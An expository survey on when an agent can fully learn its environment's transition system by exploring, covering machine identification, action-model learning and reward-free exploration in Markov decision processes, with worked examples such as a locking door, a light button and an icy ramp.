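# Learning a complete model of an environment by exploration: when it is possible and when it is not

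## What it means to recover a transition system

An agent can learn how an environment works by acting and watching what changes. If it learns every rule by which the environment changes from one state to the next, it has recovered the environment's transition system, and it can predict the result of any sequence of actions without carrying it out. Automata theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name of machine identification. Control engineers call their version system identification, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes as learning how an agent's actions relate to the evolution of its environment. AI researchers mostly call it learning a world model. In much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent looks for behaviour that earns a high reward and need not learn anything that doesn't affect that reward.

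### States, actions and observations

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the state or states that can follow each action in each state. In *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021) write the function as T(s, a), the set of possible outcomes of action a in state s. The system is deterministic if each action has exactly one outcome in each state.

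Take a door with a handle and a key. It has three states (open, shut and locked) and two actions (use the handle, turn the key). The handle opens a shut door and shuts an open one. The key locks a shut door and unlocks a locked one, and has no effect while the door stands open. The whole transition function fits in a table of six entries:

| State | Use the handle | Turn the key |
|---|---|---|
| open | shut | open |
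| shut | open | locked |
| locked | locked | shut |

The entry for using the handle on a locked door follows a convention of Bolander and colleagues. They replace the action "open the door" with "try to open the door", which always has an outcome. If the door is locked, the state stays as it was. They call an action of this kind universally applicable. Without this convention, the entry could be left blank, on the grounds that nobody can perform "open the door" on a locked door.

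An observation function, which gives what the agent perceives in each state, completes the description. If a small window above the lock shows red when the bolt is across, the three states all look different, and the door is fully observable. If tape covers the window, "shut" and "locked" look the same. The table has not changed, but the position of the bolt is now hidden state.

### One trial per transition

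If the agent can observe which state it is in, it can fill in the transition table by trying each action once in each state. One trial is enough because in a deterministic system a second would give the same result.

Suppose the agent starts at the open door. It turns the key and nothing happens. It uses the handle and the door shuts, then uses the handle again and the door opens. Both entries for the open door are now full, so the agent shuts the door again to try the key there. The door locks. The agent tries the handle, which has no effect, and then turns the key back. Six of these seven moves filled an entry, and the fourth only returned the agent to the shut door. Someone who already had the table could have made all six transitions in six moves.

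The same procedure works on any finite system that is strongly connected, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other. If the current state has an untried action, the agent tries it. Otherwise, the agent follows known transitions to the nearest state that has one. If it cannot reach such a state through known transitions, it has tried every action in every state it can reach, and none of those actions leads outside that group of states. In a strongly connected system, such a group must contain every state, so the agent has learned the whole system. The agent can therefore tell when it has finished, even if it was never told how many states there are.

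The agent needs at most one walk for each transition, and a shortest walk takes fewer moves than there are states because it never visits a state twice. The total number of moves is therefore at most the number of states times the number of transitions. *The Power of a Pebble* (Bender, Fernández and colleagues, 2002) gives this bound for greedy search on a directed graph with labelled vertices, and reports that more refined methods improve on it. For the door, the bound is 3 × 6 = 18 moves, well above the seven in the example. Where every move works in both directions, depth-first search explores the graph in time proportional to the number of edges, so one-way moves can lengthen exploration by a factor as large as the number of states.

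### What the argument takes for granted

The argument rests on six assumptions.

- The agent sees the state. If it does not, it cannot tell which row of the table it is filling in; a lone robot in a graph of identical vertices, as Bender and colleagues point out, cannot even decide whether the graph has one vertex or many.
- Outcomes are certain. If they are random, a single trial shows one thing that can happen and leaves open what else can.
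- The set of states is finite. If it is infinite, the agent never runs out of untried entries.
- The agent knows all its actions. If it has overlooked one, a whole column is missing, and nothing in the other columns gives the gap away.
- The agent can try every action everywhere. If it cannot, no trial will fill some of the entries, and it has to learn separately where each action is available.
- The system is strongly connected, or the agent has a reset. If neither holds, one move can put part of the table out of reach for good.

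The last of these is perhaps the easiest to underestimate. Suppose the key snaps off when the agent locks the door, so the door can't be unlocked again. If the agent locks the door right after shutting it, it will never find out what the handle does when the door is shut but unlocked. A reset, meaning a way to return to a fixed starting state at will, solves this problem as long as the agent can reach every other state from the start.

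Knowing the form of the equation that governs an environment can replace the assumption that the environment has finitely many states. Control engineers routinely work with systems that have infinitely many. A standard model, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* uses as an example, is s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·a(t) + w(t), where s(t) is a list of numbers describing the state, a(t) the action, w(t) random noise, and A and B unknown matrices. Nobody could try each action in each state of such a system. But the two matrices hold finitely many numbers, and every trial gives information about those same numbers, so the learner can generalise. This works only if the engineer is right about the form of the equation.

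The assumptions also depend on one another, since the agent needs to know the number of states only when they are hidden. A taped-over door might behave normally for a thousand turns of the key and jam on the next because a counter inside the lock had run out. However many times the door has worked, the lock could contain a longer counter. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* gives the general result that no algorithm can identify every machine of this sort when the number of states is unknown.

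### Moore's sealed machines

The study of such limits began with Edward Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", a set of thought experiments on devices that the experimenter cannot open. As Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) summarise it in *Deterministic Automata*, the experimenter feeds a finite sequence of inputs to a machine, records the outputs, and tries to work out its starting state. This can be impossible even with a complete diagram of the machine. The first input may send two different starting states to the same state with the same outputs, so no later input can distinguish them, and a different first input may do the same to another pair. Physicists later used this as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty, because making one measurement rules out the other.

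Moore's question leads to the idea of indistinguishable states. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of actions produces the same observations from both. On the taped-over door, "shut" and "locked" look the same but are distinguishable, because trying the handle once gives different results. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if a machine has r states and no two are indistinguishable, some sequence of r − 1 inputs will separate any given pair, and no smaller number is enough for every machine.

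If the lock also contained a wheel that made half a turn whenever the agent turned the key and affected nothing else, the door would have six physical states instead of three, but no experiment from outside could reveal the difference. Calude and colleagues give the smallest example. One machine has two states, each of which emits 0 and leads back to itself on the only input. Another has a single state that does the same, so the two machines behave identically even though their diagrams differ.

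### Three standards of success

Whether an agent has "recovered" the system depends on what its model has to match. Under the strictest standard, the model must be the same graph as the environment, up to a renaming of the states. Formally, there must be a one-to-one pairing, called an isomorphism, between the model's states and the real ones. Paired states must give the same observation, and an action must lead from one state to another in the model exactly when it does so between their partners in the environment. Bender and colleagues set their robot this goal and also require it to mark its current position on the map.

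Behavioural equivalence is a weaker standard, which requires only that the model give the same observations as the environment for every sequence of actions. An agent that leaves out the idle wheel meets it. No experimenter can demand more, because no experiment can distinguish two models that agree in this way. Calude and colleagues prove that merging indistinguishable states produces the smallest machine with a given behaviour, and that any two smallest machines are the same up to renaming. So if the environment has no indistinguishable states (it is then called reduced), a smallest model with the right behaviour also has the right graph. For this reason, Yannakakis (2006), in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, includes being reduced among the assumptions of the machine identification problem, along with strong connection and a known bound on the number of states.

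Random outcomes require a third standard. If a worn latch lets the handle open the shut door nine times in ten, no finite number of trials can establish this probability with certainty. The usual standard requires each estimated probability to be within a chosen error ε of the true one, and the whole procedure to have at most a δ chance of failing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives a recent result of this form. It builds on an earlier proof that an investigator can recover an approximate model of the world by giving a sufficiently capable agent many goals and observing its choices. The error of the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of planning the goals require. The earlier proof assumed that the world is fully observable, finite and "communicating", which is the counterpart of strong connection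 for random outcomes.

### Being right and knowing it

A learner can have the correct model without knowing that it is correct. In *Learning to Act*, Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2017) make this precise with two notions from formal learning theory. Their learner reads a growing list of observed transitions and, after each one, either names a model or stays undecided. In finite identification, it can name a model only once, and that model must be correct. In identification in the limit, it can change its answer repeatedly as long as it eventually settles on a correct one, but it never finds out that it has settled.

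Bolander and Gierasimczuk give the example of a trick coin that always lands tails. After any number of tosses, the agent still cannot rule out that the coin is ordinary and will later land heads, so it can never be certain that it has finished learning. But after each toss it can guess that the only possible outcomes are those it has seen. With finitely many states there are finitely many outcomes to see, so the guess eventually stops changing and is then correct. Bolander and Gierasimczuk also prove that, in general, deterministic actions that the agent can try in any state allow finite identification, whereas actions that may have several outcomes allow only identification in the limit.

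### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Bolander and Gierasimczuk give their learner a list that eventually contains every possible transition, and ask whether such complete data would be enough to determine the model. Their results don't address how an agent could collect that data or how long it would take.

Whether the data could settle the model depends on what the agent can observe and which experiments it runs. Someone who only looks at the taped-over door, and never touches the handle, could watch for a year without learning about the bolt. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes equations for a system, fits their parameters, and checks whether its data can determine them. When a parameter stays uncertain, the search may not have found its value yet, or the data may be unable to fix it, in which case more searching won't help. The agent distinguishes these cases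 by computing how strongly each parameter affects the predictions for the data it has. If some combination of parameters can shift without changing any prediction, the check returns that combination, so the agent can avoid refining a number that its data cannot constrain.

Rivest and Schapire (1987), in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, brought the problem of gathering data to the fore. They imagined a robot wandering through an unknown environment and working out its structure by experiment. They considered only deterministic environments with finitely many states, and called this only a beginning. Much earlier theory had allowed the experimenter several copies of the machine, or a reset. Their robot has neither, so it must learn from one continuous experiment. They name two obstacles: the robot may be unable to reach the state that would reveal an error in its hypothesis,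 and after running one test from a state, it generally cannot go back to run another from the same state. An agent that can see which state it is in can at least recognise a state when it returns, but one that cannot needs a substitute, such as a homing sequence, a series of actions whose outputs identify the state it has ended up in.

Coverage is also an issue in recent work on learned world models. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) finds that how well data identify the effects of actions depends on the actions the agent varied least. Choosing what to try helps a good deal. In an experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a learner that chose its own transitions identified a hidden rule after an average of 11.2 transitions, compared with 14.7 for one that watched passively. The passive learner never identified two of the five rules.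 Five rules is a small sample, but those two failures matter more than the difference in speed, because the passive learner's progress had levelled off while several candidate rules remained.

A machine can also take too long to learn, even when the data would determine it completely. Yannakakis gives the standard bad case, a finite, deterministic and strongly connected machine built like a combination lock. Only one sequence of inputs leads from the first state to the last, a wrong input sends the machine back, and nothing visible changes until the last state. With d inputs and n states, the agent may have to try all d^(n−1) combinations, which is a million for ten inputs and seven states. If each of the seven states looked different, the agent could see whether each digit was correct as it entered it, and greedy search would map the entire lock in at most 7 × 70 = 490 moves.

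## A push button and a counter: visible states, certain outcomes

One of the simplest environments to learn has one light and one button, and the learner can see its full state. Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015) use it in *Learning Actions Models* to show how a learner can start with no idea what an action does and end up certain of its rule.

The light is on or off. A rule for the button therefore has two entries, one for pushing it while the light is off and one for pushing it while the light is on. Each entry has two possible values, which makes four rules:

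| Rule | Push while the light is off | Push while the light is on |
|---|---|---|
| no effect | stays off | stays on |
| on button | comes on | stays on |
| off button | stays off | goes off |
| flip button | comes on | goes off |

The learner starts with every possible entry and deletes those that an observation contradicts. If the agent pushes the button while the light is off and the light comes on, only the on button and the flip button still fit. The agent then pushes again. If the light goes off, the button is a flip button, and if the light stays on, it is an on button. Any two distinct observations identify the rule. Because outcomes are certain, distinct observations must start from different states, so two of them cover both states of the light.

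An agent that can only push the button may never see the light change. If the light is off and the button is an off button, pushing it does nothing, so the agent never learns what the button does when the light is on and cannot tell it from a button with no effect. The light never changes in four of the eight combinations of rule and starting state, and in each of those the agent is left with two candidate rules. It can still predict the result of every push it will ever make, so not knowing which rule is right matters only if someone else can switch the light.

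### A two-bit counter

Bolander and Gierasimczuk's second example is a binary counter whose only action is to add one. With two digits, it runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and then returns to 00. A learner that doesn't know what the action does must allow that each of the four states might lead to any of the four, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 deterministic rules. Each of the first four observations fixes the outcome for one more state, leaving 64 rules, then 16, then 4 and finally 1.

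Here the agent can easily collect the data itself. The counter cycles through all its states, so four presses from any starting point are enough.

The learner can write down the result as a table of four entries or as three conditional rules. If the last digit is 0, it becomes 1. If the digits are 01, they become 10. If they are 11, they become 00. A counter with n digits needs 2^n table entries but only n + 1 rules, so a 20-digit counter needs either 1,048,576 entries or 21 rules. Bolander and Gierasimczuk give one method for learning the table and another for learning the rules. Both methods require observing the action in every state before they produce a result, so the rules take no fewer experiments to learn than the table.

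### Why the learner can be certain

The two examples are instances of Bolander and Gierasimczuk's theorem that deterministic actions are finitely identifiable if the agent can try them in any state. The theorem assumes that finitely many yes/no facts describe the state and that the agent can observe all of them. (No agent could learn an action whose only effect was on a fact it never sees.)

The proof uses a definite finite tell-tale set, which is learning theory's term for a finite set of observations that fits only one of the models under consideration. If a program can compute such a set for each model, the learner can wait until its observations include some model's tell-tale set and then name that model. Conversely, when a learner becomes certain of a model, the observations it has read so far form a tell-tale set for that model.

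Bolander and Gierasimczuk show in the longer version of their paper that the complete transition table is enough to identify a deterministic action. The table is finite because n facts allow only 2^n states. Any deterministic model that contains every transition in the table must be the same model, because each state already has its one outcome and no further transitions can be added.

If the environment could follow any deterministic rule, the learner must observe what happens in every state. If it misses even one, another rule with a different outcome for that state would also fit everything the learner has seen.

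A learner that knows more at the start can manage with fewer observations. Bolander and Gierasimczuk also consider unconditional actions, which set some facts to true, set others to false and leave the rest alone, regardless of the current state. With 20 facts there are 3^20 such actions, about 3.5 billion, but two observations are enough to identify the right one if every fact has opposite values at the start of the two observations. The learner then sees what the action does to each fact both when it starts true and when it starts false, and only one of the three possible effects can match both results.

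### A coin that has always landed tails

The proof fails if an action can have more than one outcome in the same state, because one outcome no longer rules out another. Bolander and Gierasimczuk turn their trick coin example into a general argument.

Adding one more possible outcome in one state turns any deterministic rule into a second rule. For the coin, the first rule is "always tails" (a trick coin) and the second is "tails or heads" (an ordinary coin). A learner that could identify both rules with certainty would have to announce the trick coin after seeing some number of tails in a row. But an ordinary coin can produce the same run of tails and then land heads, after the learner has already given its only answer. Waiting longer would only delay the mistake. So no learner can identify both rules with certainty, which leaves only identification in the limit.

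How much the agent learns from a toss depends on what it already knew. If it knows that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which side, a single toss gives the answer. Likewise, two pushes identify a flip button only if the agent can assume that the button is deterministic. Two different results from the same state would refute that assumption, but no number of pushes can confirm it. An agent in the real world would usually need some other reason to believe that a device is deterministic, such as knowing how the device was built.

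### The cost of having no structure

Twenty yes/no facts give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, and a learner that knows only that an action is deterministic has to try it in every state. At one trial a second, this takes 12 days for each action. With 30 facts, it takes 34 years. Neither figure includes the moves needed to get from one state to another.

The theorem does not cover those moves, because it assumes complete data. Bolander and Gierasimczuk call their learner "reactive" because it has no influence over what it observes next. They leave two cases for later work, a "proactive" learner that chooses its own actions and a learner whose observations come from one continuous sequence of actions.

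Complete data may not even exist. Another of the paper's examples is a circuit with two switches and a bulb that lights only when both are closed. Three yes/no facts describe the circuit, which gives eight combinations, but only four can occur in a working circuit because the switches determine whether the bulb is lit. A learner that requires data on all eight would wait forever, even after the agent has flipped the switches and seen all four possible states. An agent that explores the circuit by itself avoids this problem if it counts only the states it can reach.

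### Actions as lists of facts

Planning researchers have long avoided enormous tables by assuming that actions have a simple form. In STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, an action has a list of preconditions, which must hold for it to work, and a list of effects, the facts it makes true or false. If the preconditions hold, the effects are always the same, so what an agent learns from one success applies to many states it has never visited.

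Suppose a printer prints if it has paper and its lid is closed. The agent can see both conditions and whether there is a page in the tray, but it doesn't know which of the three matter. After each attempt, it sees whether the printer printed.

| Trial | Paper | Lid | Tray | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | closed | empty | prints | any of these three facts may matter |
| 2 | no | closed | empty | fails | printing requires paper |
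| 3 | yes | open | empty | fails | printing requires a closed lid |
| 4 | yes | closed | has a page | prints | the tray does not matter |

Four trials are enough to determine the preconditions for all eight states. With 20 facts, the agent would need one success and then at most 20 more trials, each changing one fact, for a total of 21 instead of more than a million. This requires that the agent can change the facts one at a time.

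*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into an algorithm for STRIPS-like actions. It uses version spaces, a technique from the early 1980s that represents all the hypotheses that still fit by storing only the most cautious and the most permissive. For preconditions, the most cautious hypothesis at the start is that the action requires every fact, and the most permissive is that it requires none. After a success, the learner removes from the cautious list every fact that did not hold at the time. A failure means that the action requires at least one of the missing facts. If only one fact on the cautious list was missing, the learner adds it to the permissive list. If several were missing, the learner has to keep several alternative permissive lists until further trials distinguish between them. The printer trials above change one thing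 at a time to avoid this.

When the cautious and permissive lists coincide, the learner knows the preconditions and can tell that it has learned them. To learn the effects, it collects every fact that has changed during a successful trial. It may still be unable to tell whether a precondition is also an effect. For example, if a printer works only with its lid closed, no trial can show whether printing also closes the lid. The two descriptions are behaviourally equivalent because they produce the same transitions.

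An agent can use the two extremes long before they meet. Any plan that works in the cautious model will work in reality, and if no plan works even in the permissive model, none exists. If no hypothesis fits the data, either some observations were wrong or the real action does not have the assumed form. This check partly guards against a wrong assumption about form, and a learner that fills in a table has no equivalent.

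Aineto and Scala tested their algorithm on four standard planning domains. They had an existing planner solve 20 random problems in each and recorded its moves as successes, then produced failures by attempting random actions along the way. In the original domains, no new successes turned up after the second problem, so they added extra parameters to the actions to make learning harder. Even then, the learner received only 64 to 169 distinct successes per domain, along with 166 to 903 failures. But the planner that produced the successes already had the correct rules, so the learner never had to find a success by itself, which can take most of the effort.

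### Finding the first success

Walsh and Littman (2008) proved in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* that no agent can efficiently learn STRIPS actions in general from raw experience, because preconditions can be long. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and starts only if all are in the right position. Each failed attempt rules out one combination but doesn't show which switches were wrong, so the agent may need 1,048,576 attempts to start the machine. Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern (2011) compared a closely related learning problem to guessing an unknown password in *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning*.

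The agent can always see every switch, so hidden state does not cause the difficulty. Yannakakis's combination lock becomes easy once its states look different from one another, but it has only seven states. Twenty switches have over a million states, and seeing the current state does not help much if nearly all of them give the same result.

Walsh and Littman offer two remedies. One is to limit the number of preconditions. If the agent knows that an action over 20 facts has at most three preconditions, there are 9,921 possible lists of preconditions, instead of about 3.5 billion without a limit. If the agent tries the action only in states where at least one remaining list would allow it, each failure eliminates at least one list. Successes are also much more common, since three preconditions hold in one state out of eight. For a fixed limit, the number of possible lists grows only as a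 power of the number of facts.

The other remedy is a teacher who can show the agent a solution on request. This works for preconditions of any length, because the solution includes a successful use of the action. After one success, the agent can proceed as with the printer. Walsh and Littman adapted the teacher method to descriptions of web services, where an action may also create new objects.

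Mehta and colleagues point out that a rule with a short description can be hard to learn, even when states are visible and outcomes certain. If an action can depend on the facts through an arbitrary Boolean formula, no efficient learner exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Efficient learning requires a structure that lets the learner draw conclusions from a few trials.

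### Planning the next experiment

Mehta and colleagues also worked out how an agent could find useful experiments without a teacher. Their agent begins with every candidate rule, so its model predicts several outcomes for the same action in the same state. It looks for a state where the predictions conflict, plans a route there and performs the action. The result eliminates at least one candidate. An unexpected outcome on the way also eliminates a candidate. The agent stops when it can no longer reach a state where its model predicts more than one outcome for an action.

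They prove that the number of planning attempts this takes grows only polynomially, on two main conditions. The part of the environment the agent lives in must be strongly connected, and each rule may involve only a small number k of variables. For k = 3 and 20 yes/no facts, their formula gives about 850,000 candidate rules per action, compared with about 1.05 million states. The gap is much larger with 40 facts, which give about 7.3 million candidate rules per action and 1.1 trillion states.

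Mehta and colleagues also guarantee less than full recovery of the transition system. They ask for an "adequate" model, one that contains only real transitions and yields a plan for every goal the agent could achieve. They compare it to knowing a city well enough to travel between any two places of interest, which requires only one connected set of routes. This is a more sensible target for many purposes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model covers transitions the agent never needed.

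### Exploration experiments in 2026

Plain STRIPS actions are too simple for many household tasks. Wiping a plate with a sponge cleans it if the sponge is clean, but makes it dirtier if the sponge is dirty. If a can is standing on the plate, wiping also knocks it off, although the command mentioned only the sponge and the plate. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes OHCAM, a system that learns such actions by experiment.

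OHCAM starts with simple candidate rules for each possible effect (it never happens, or it always does) and adds conditions one at a time as needed to fit the data. A rule's score is c·log α + e·log ε, where c is its number of conditions, e its number of wrong predictions, and α and ε are constants between 0 and 1. Both logarithms are negative, so an extra condition raises the score only if it prevents enough errors. To choose an action, the agent compares the candidate rules' predictions, giving more weight to more probable rules, and prefers actions for which the weighted predictions are most evenly divided. Because the most informative state may be several moves away, it simulates short sequences of actions and takes the first step of the best one.

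Jewett and colleagues gave OHCAM 100 actions in each of six planning domains and ran five trials. A planner then used the learned rules to try to solve ten new problems per domain, which were harder than the training problems. They compared OHCAM with other methods, including OLAM, which also chooses its own actions but can learn only plain STRIPS effects, and Conditional-SAM, which learns conditional effects from data that someone else has collected. Conditional-SAM received demonstrations from a planner that knew the true rules, with some random actions mixed in. The average percentage of problems solved was as follows:

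| Domain | OHCAM | OLAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96 | 20 | 100 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Miconic | 100 | 0 | 82 |
| CityCar | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 0 |

OLAM explores actively, but in five of the six domains it never learned a model that could solve a single problem, because the form it assumes for the rules is too narrow. Conditional-SAM struggles in the larger domains because it allows an action only where its observations establish the result, and 100 actions provide too few observations.

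OHCAM did far worse when Jewett and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen actions than when it chose its own. Within 100 self-chosen actions, it caught up with versions trained on the expert demonstrations. The competing methods also solved more problems when they learned from OHCAM's data than from random data. So the improvement comes at least partly from the choice of experiments, and other learners can benefit from it too.

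These scores measure success at solving problems, not whether the model recovers the transition system. A model with a wrong rule for some rare situation gets full marks if none of the ten problems involves that situation. OHCAM also starts with a good deal of knowledge, including the list of facts that describe the world and the objects each action applies to. Its result is never certain, because it returns the most probable model when its budget runs out.

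Jewett and colleagues accepted this last limitation to cope with errors in perception. A learner that discards a rule after one wrong prediction will discard the true rule the first time a camera misreads the scene. OHCAM only lowers the rule's score. When they corrupted up to 40% of the observed facts and allowed 250 actions, OHCAM's success rate fell gradually, while the other methods' rates dropped sharply. They also tried it on a robot arm that stacked magnetic blocks and cleaned plates, with errors in about 5% of cases. After 250 actions, the robot solved all ten block problems and all five cleaning problems. A model without conditional effects solved 20% of the block problems and 40% of the cleaning problems.

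All these methods take the list of facts as given. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) tries to learn the facts as well, from pairs of images taken before and after an action. The system first groups images into states, then searches for a set of yes/no facts, with preconditions and effects for each action, that would explain the recorded transitions. It doesn't explore, so it learns only from actions that someone else carried out successfully. Successes alone cannot determine an action's preconditions, because they are all consistent with the action having none. Ajith and Chamzas therefore treat an action's absence from the record in a given state as weak evidence that it is impossible there. They acknowledge that nobody may have tried it, so they let the system make exceptions with a penalty. An agent able to act in the environment could check by trying the action once.

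## Visible states, random outcomes: estimating transition probabilities

If an action can have several outcomes in the same state, a complete model has to include the probability of each one. For example, suppose a robot is on an icy ramp with four positions, numbered from 0 at the bottom to 3 at the top. The robot can see its position and can either climb or wait. Climbing usually fails, and the robot then slides all the way down.

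| Position | Climb | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves to 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise stays at 0 | stays at 0 |
| 1 | moves to 2 with probability 0.1, otherwise slides to 0 | stays at 1 |
| 2 | moves to 3 with probability 0.1, otherwise slides to 0 | stays at 2 |
| 3 | stays at 3 with probability 0.5, otherwise slides to 0 | stays at 3 |

The ramp is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, define an MDP by its states, its actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to one. Their definition also gives each state a random payoff, which matters only once the agent has a goal.

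"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The robot's tenth attempt to climb from position 1 is just as likely to succeed as its first. Each attempt is an independent trial, so the robot can estimate the probabilities by counting outcomes.

### How many trials one probability takes

Suppose the robot tries to climb the ramp from the bottom ten times and succeeds once. The true probability of success might be 0.1, but 0.05 or 0.2 could easily produce the same result. More trials narrow the range but never reduce it to a single value. As with the door's worn latch, a "complete" model of the ramp can only mean one that is correct to within a chosen error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

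Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of trials. If an outcome has probability p, the chance that its observed frequency in n independent trials differs from p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, both ε and δ are 0.05, so n = ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8. The robot needs 738 trials to estimate one probability, whereas one trial would be enough for a deterministic action.

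Increasing precision takes many more trials than increasing confidence. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the number of trials to 18,445, but raising the confidence to 99% raises it only to 1,060. For the same reason, getting every probability in the table right at once takes relatively few extra trials. The ramp has four positions, two actions and four conceivable next positions, so the table has 32 probabilities. If the robot divides its 5% chance of failure equally among them, it needs 1,431 trials of each action in each position, about twice as many as for a single probability.

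Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of p, so it overstates the number of trials needed when an outcome is very likely or very unlikely. For p = 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives about 140 trials instead of 738. An agent that detects which outcomes are nearly certain can use its remaining trials to estimate other probabilities.

Even the list of possible outcomes stays uncertain, because no finite number of trials can rule out an outcome that hasn't appeared. For example, an outcome that occurs on average once in 250 trials has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 738 trials.

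### Waiting for a rare state

These figures assume that the robot is already in the right position. Suppose it works in episodes of four moves and starts each one at the bottom. To try climbing from the top, it must first succeed three times in a row, which happens once in 1,000 episodes. Collecting 738 trials there takes about 738,000 episodes, or nearly three million moves. The robot can collect as many trials at the bottom in fewer than 738 episodes, since every episode starts there.

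A robot that picks its actions at random climbs on all four moves in one episode out of 16, so it would need about 11.8 million episodes. Always climbing reduces this to 738,000, but no strategy can reduce it further.

Acting at random can be much slower on longer chains. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach remote states. An agent can avoid this by planning routes to the states it knows least about.

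### E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh turned this idea into an algorithm called E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"). E3 needs no reset, and it is guaranteed to come close to the best achievable reward after a number of actions that grows polynomially with the number of states and a few other quantities. Earlier results for general MDPs were asymptotic. For example, the popular method Q-learning finds the best behaviour if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but this result does not limit how long that takes.

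E3 divides states into known and unknown, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* explains. A state becomes known once the agent has visited it often enough. The agent uses its model of the known states to plan how to collect reward among them or reach an unknown state.

The bound also depends on how long good behaviour takes to produce reward. Kearns and Singh explain why with an example that has two states and a single action, which leads from the first state to the second with a small probability Δ. Reaching the second state takes about 1/Δ steps, and no algorithm can get there faster because there is only one action to choose.

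Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) simplified the method in *R-MAX*. Their agent always has a complete model, which may be wrong. The model initially gives the highest possible reward to every action in every state, so the agent seeks out what it hasn't tried just by pursuing reward. It corrects the model as it observes what happens.

Both methods were designed to earn reward, so an agent using them may stop exploring once it has found a good source of reward. Jin and colleagues describe a variant of R-max that only explores. Its model assigns a reward of 0 to known states and 1 to unknown states, so the agent keeps heading for unknown states. This variant covers the environment but takes many more episodes than the method they propose.

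### Exploring before the goal is known

Jin and colleagues call their setting reward-free exploration. The agent first explores for several episodes without any reward. Someone then sets a goal by assigning a reward to each state and action, and the agent has to plan for it without further experiments. The same data must work for any number of goals, even ones chosen to expose gaps in the data. The method has four steps.

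1. The agent learns how to reach each state. For every state and every step of the episode, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it. On the ramp, the reward for being at the top after three moves teaches the robot to climb three times. The agent saves the policies (rules for choosing actions) from this training, and changes them to pick an action at random on arrival so that it tries every action there.
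2. It collects data by running policies drawn at random from this collection.
3. It builds an empirical model by counting. The estimated probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ is the number of times this happened, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s.
4. When someone names a goal, the agent finds the best policy in the empirical model, using a standard planning method such as value iteration.

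The agent doesn't have to learn about every state. If even the best policy for reaching a state almost never gets there, no plan can gain much from it. Jin and colleagues call a state "significant" at a given step if some policy has at least a chosen probability of reaching it at that step, and their guarantee covers only these states.

They set this threshold at ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is now the amount by which a plan's expected total reward may fall short of the best possible. Each step gives a reward of at most 1, so an episode gives at most H. Ignoring a state at a step where the agent reaches it with probability below the threshold therefore lowers the expected total reward by less than H·ε/(2SH²) = ε/(2SH). There are S·H combinations of state and step, so ignoring all the insignificant ones lowers it by less than ε/2.

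On the ramp, S and H are both 4, and the robot can reach the top with probability 0.001. When ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.0008, so the robot has to learn about the top. Raising ε to 0.2 raises the threshold to about 0.0016, and the robot can then leave the top out. The threshold is lower than it needs to be, since a robot that treats the top as worthless loses at most 0.001 points in a four-move episode.

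### The cost of being ready for any goal

Jin and colleagues prove that their method needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions. This bound omits constants, logarithmic factors (including the one for the chance of failure) and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. If the agent knows its one goal from the start, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Preparing for any goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly the number of states.

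The number of states is squared because the agent has to learn about transitions from S states to S states. The first factor of S arises because each state needs its own trials. The second comes from the number of possible goals. An agent with one known goal only needs to estimate one number per action, the average reward that follows it. If any goal is possible, someone might later reward any group of next states, so the agent must know the probability of landing in each group.

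There are 2^S such groups. Dividing the allowed chance of failure, δ, equally among them changes the ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's formula to S·ln(2) + ln(2/δ), which grows linearly with S. With 100 possible next states and the same 0.05 error and 95% confidence, the learner must try each action in each state about 14,600 times instead of 738.

The lower bound shows that this much exploration is necessary. Jin and colleagues construct an environment in which a branching path leads to any of n states, where n is a fixed fraction of S. From each of these, every action leads to one of 2n final states with almost equal probabilities, and the agent only has to learn the slight differences. A later goal can reward any state on the path and any of the final states, so success can depend on any part of the table, and the agent has to estimate all of it.

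Exploration takes fewer samples when the list of possible goals is shorter. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, cite an algorithm for N possible goals that needs a number of samples growing with S·log(N) instead of S², where S is the number of states.

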